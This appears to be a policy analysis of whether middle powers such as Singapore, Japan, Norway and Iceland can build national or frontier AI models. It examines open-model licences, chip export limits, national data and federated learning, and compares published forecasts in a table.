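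Singapore is an example of how builders respond to the supply of open models. It decided in late 2022 to build its own models. Its team trained small models from scratch for the first version because the licence for the first Llama model ruled out commercial use, then switched to adapting open models once licences loosened. If usable open models became scarce again, more countries would probably train from scratch. Their models could partly replace the missing ones, since 43 of the 50 language-model projects in the January Index had released their weights or planned to.

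A country aiming for the frontier would also lose the chance to study the leaders' designs and train on their models' answers. Leicht thinks a new team would also need the leaders' closed coding tools until it had built its own, and Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rivals.

Tighter limits on chip exports would hit Japan and the UAE hardest. Noetra's data centre is not due to open until June 2028, so a new American rule could block it before any model is trained there. By contrast, a team adapting a model for one language could manage with a couple of hundred chips it already owned. Middle powers have some leverage, since South Korea makes about 80% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Leicht suggests that a coalition could threaten to withhold such supplies, but calls this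 highly risky.

Withholding an archive from a frontier developer would reduce its models' general ability very little. It could preserve a national model's lead on facts that appear nowhere else, provided the national model's developers could still train on the archive. Even then, the gain might be small, as it was for the Norwegian model adapted from Mistral 7B.

### How data could count for more

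Records from hospitals, ministries and factories are the data most likely to matter more than their volume suggests. Brookings argues that other countries cannot easily copy Japan's factory data, and that middle powers should concentrate on robotics and critical infrastructure rather than general models. Governments have begun to back specialized models, including one for shipbuilding in South Korea and one for finance in Taiwan.

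Federated learning lets institutions train a shared model without pooling their records. Each institution trains the model on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* reports that France's computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on this. The finished model can still memorise some of the records, so searching them is safer than training on them. A Singaporean agency keeps its files in a private database and uses a commercial model to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter.

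Forecasters should raise their estimates for the general frontier only if an experiment like Norway's shows that national records improve a model's mathematics, coding or scientific reasoning.

Developers can also use conversations with users to learn where a model fails and which answers people prefer. *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, from Japan's Digital Agency, describes a trial of three Japanese models in government offices, intended partly to improve them through feedback. Foreign companies have far more of this data. OpenAI has over 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India alone, according to BCG. Developers of a national model need users before they can collect such data, but *Buy versus Build* warns that people may prefer the commercial alternatives.

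A government can also trade data for access to a foreign model. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Iceland did so with OpenAI, in a partnership to preserve its language. Good Icelandic text is valuable to a developer because the web has so little of it. Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends that middle powers offer AI companies specialised capabilities in return for guaranteed long-term access to the companies' models, and Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that these countries host data centres.

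Data gives a country little leverage in bargaining for access to frontier models because, unlike electricity, text cannot be withdrawn once a developer has trained on it. A deal with a company also does not bind that company's government, so a contract with Anthropic would not have helped when the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Bargaining can improve a country's access to frontier models, but it does not make the country more likely to build one.

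### What published forecasts say about data

Forecasts of middle powers' prospects disagree about the frontier, but none of them depends on national data.

| Source | Forecast or assessment | Role of data |
|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies could reach the frontier together | Mostly public already, though members could pool specialised data |
| Leicht | Possible for about $500 billion, but politically unrealistic | No separate budget |
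| Europe 2031 | By 2031 the United States has just under 70% of AI compute, China 15%, Europe 5% and everyone else 11% | None |
| BCG | Middle powers trail the United States and China, and the EU is the strongest of them | One of six factors |
| Brookings | No middle power can match the United States or China at every level | Useful in industry and robotics |

BCG gives data the most formal weight, but it measures data by the number of mobile-broadband subscriptions and the price of a data plan. Those figures indicate how much digital activity a country has. They don't measure how much text its developers can legally use, or whether foreign developers already have that text.

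Abecassis and colleagues are the most optimistic, and their case rests largely on European computing plans. In an article about the proposal, they expected five large EU data centres, each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. Brookings reports that the European Commission opened the tender for these sites only on July 30, 2026. Even on the original schedule, 500,000 chips would have been about a sixth of what Leicht thinks such a project needs.

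The forecasters may neglect restricted data partly because it is hard to count, while chips show up in company accounts and satellite images. But they also disagree about politics, money and the value of catching up, and data does not settle those disputes. Europe 2031 includes an alternative scenario in which Europe triples its share of compute to 15% by building more data centres and using its place in the chip supply chain to secure more American-made chips.
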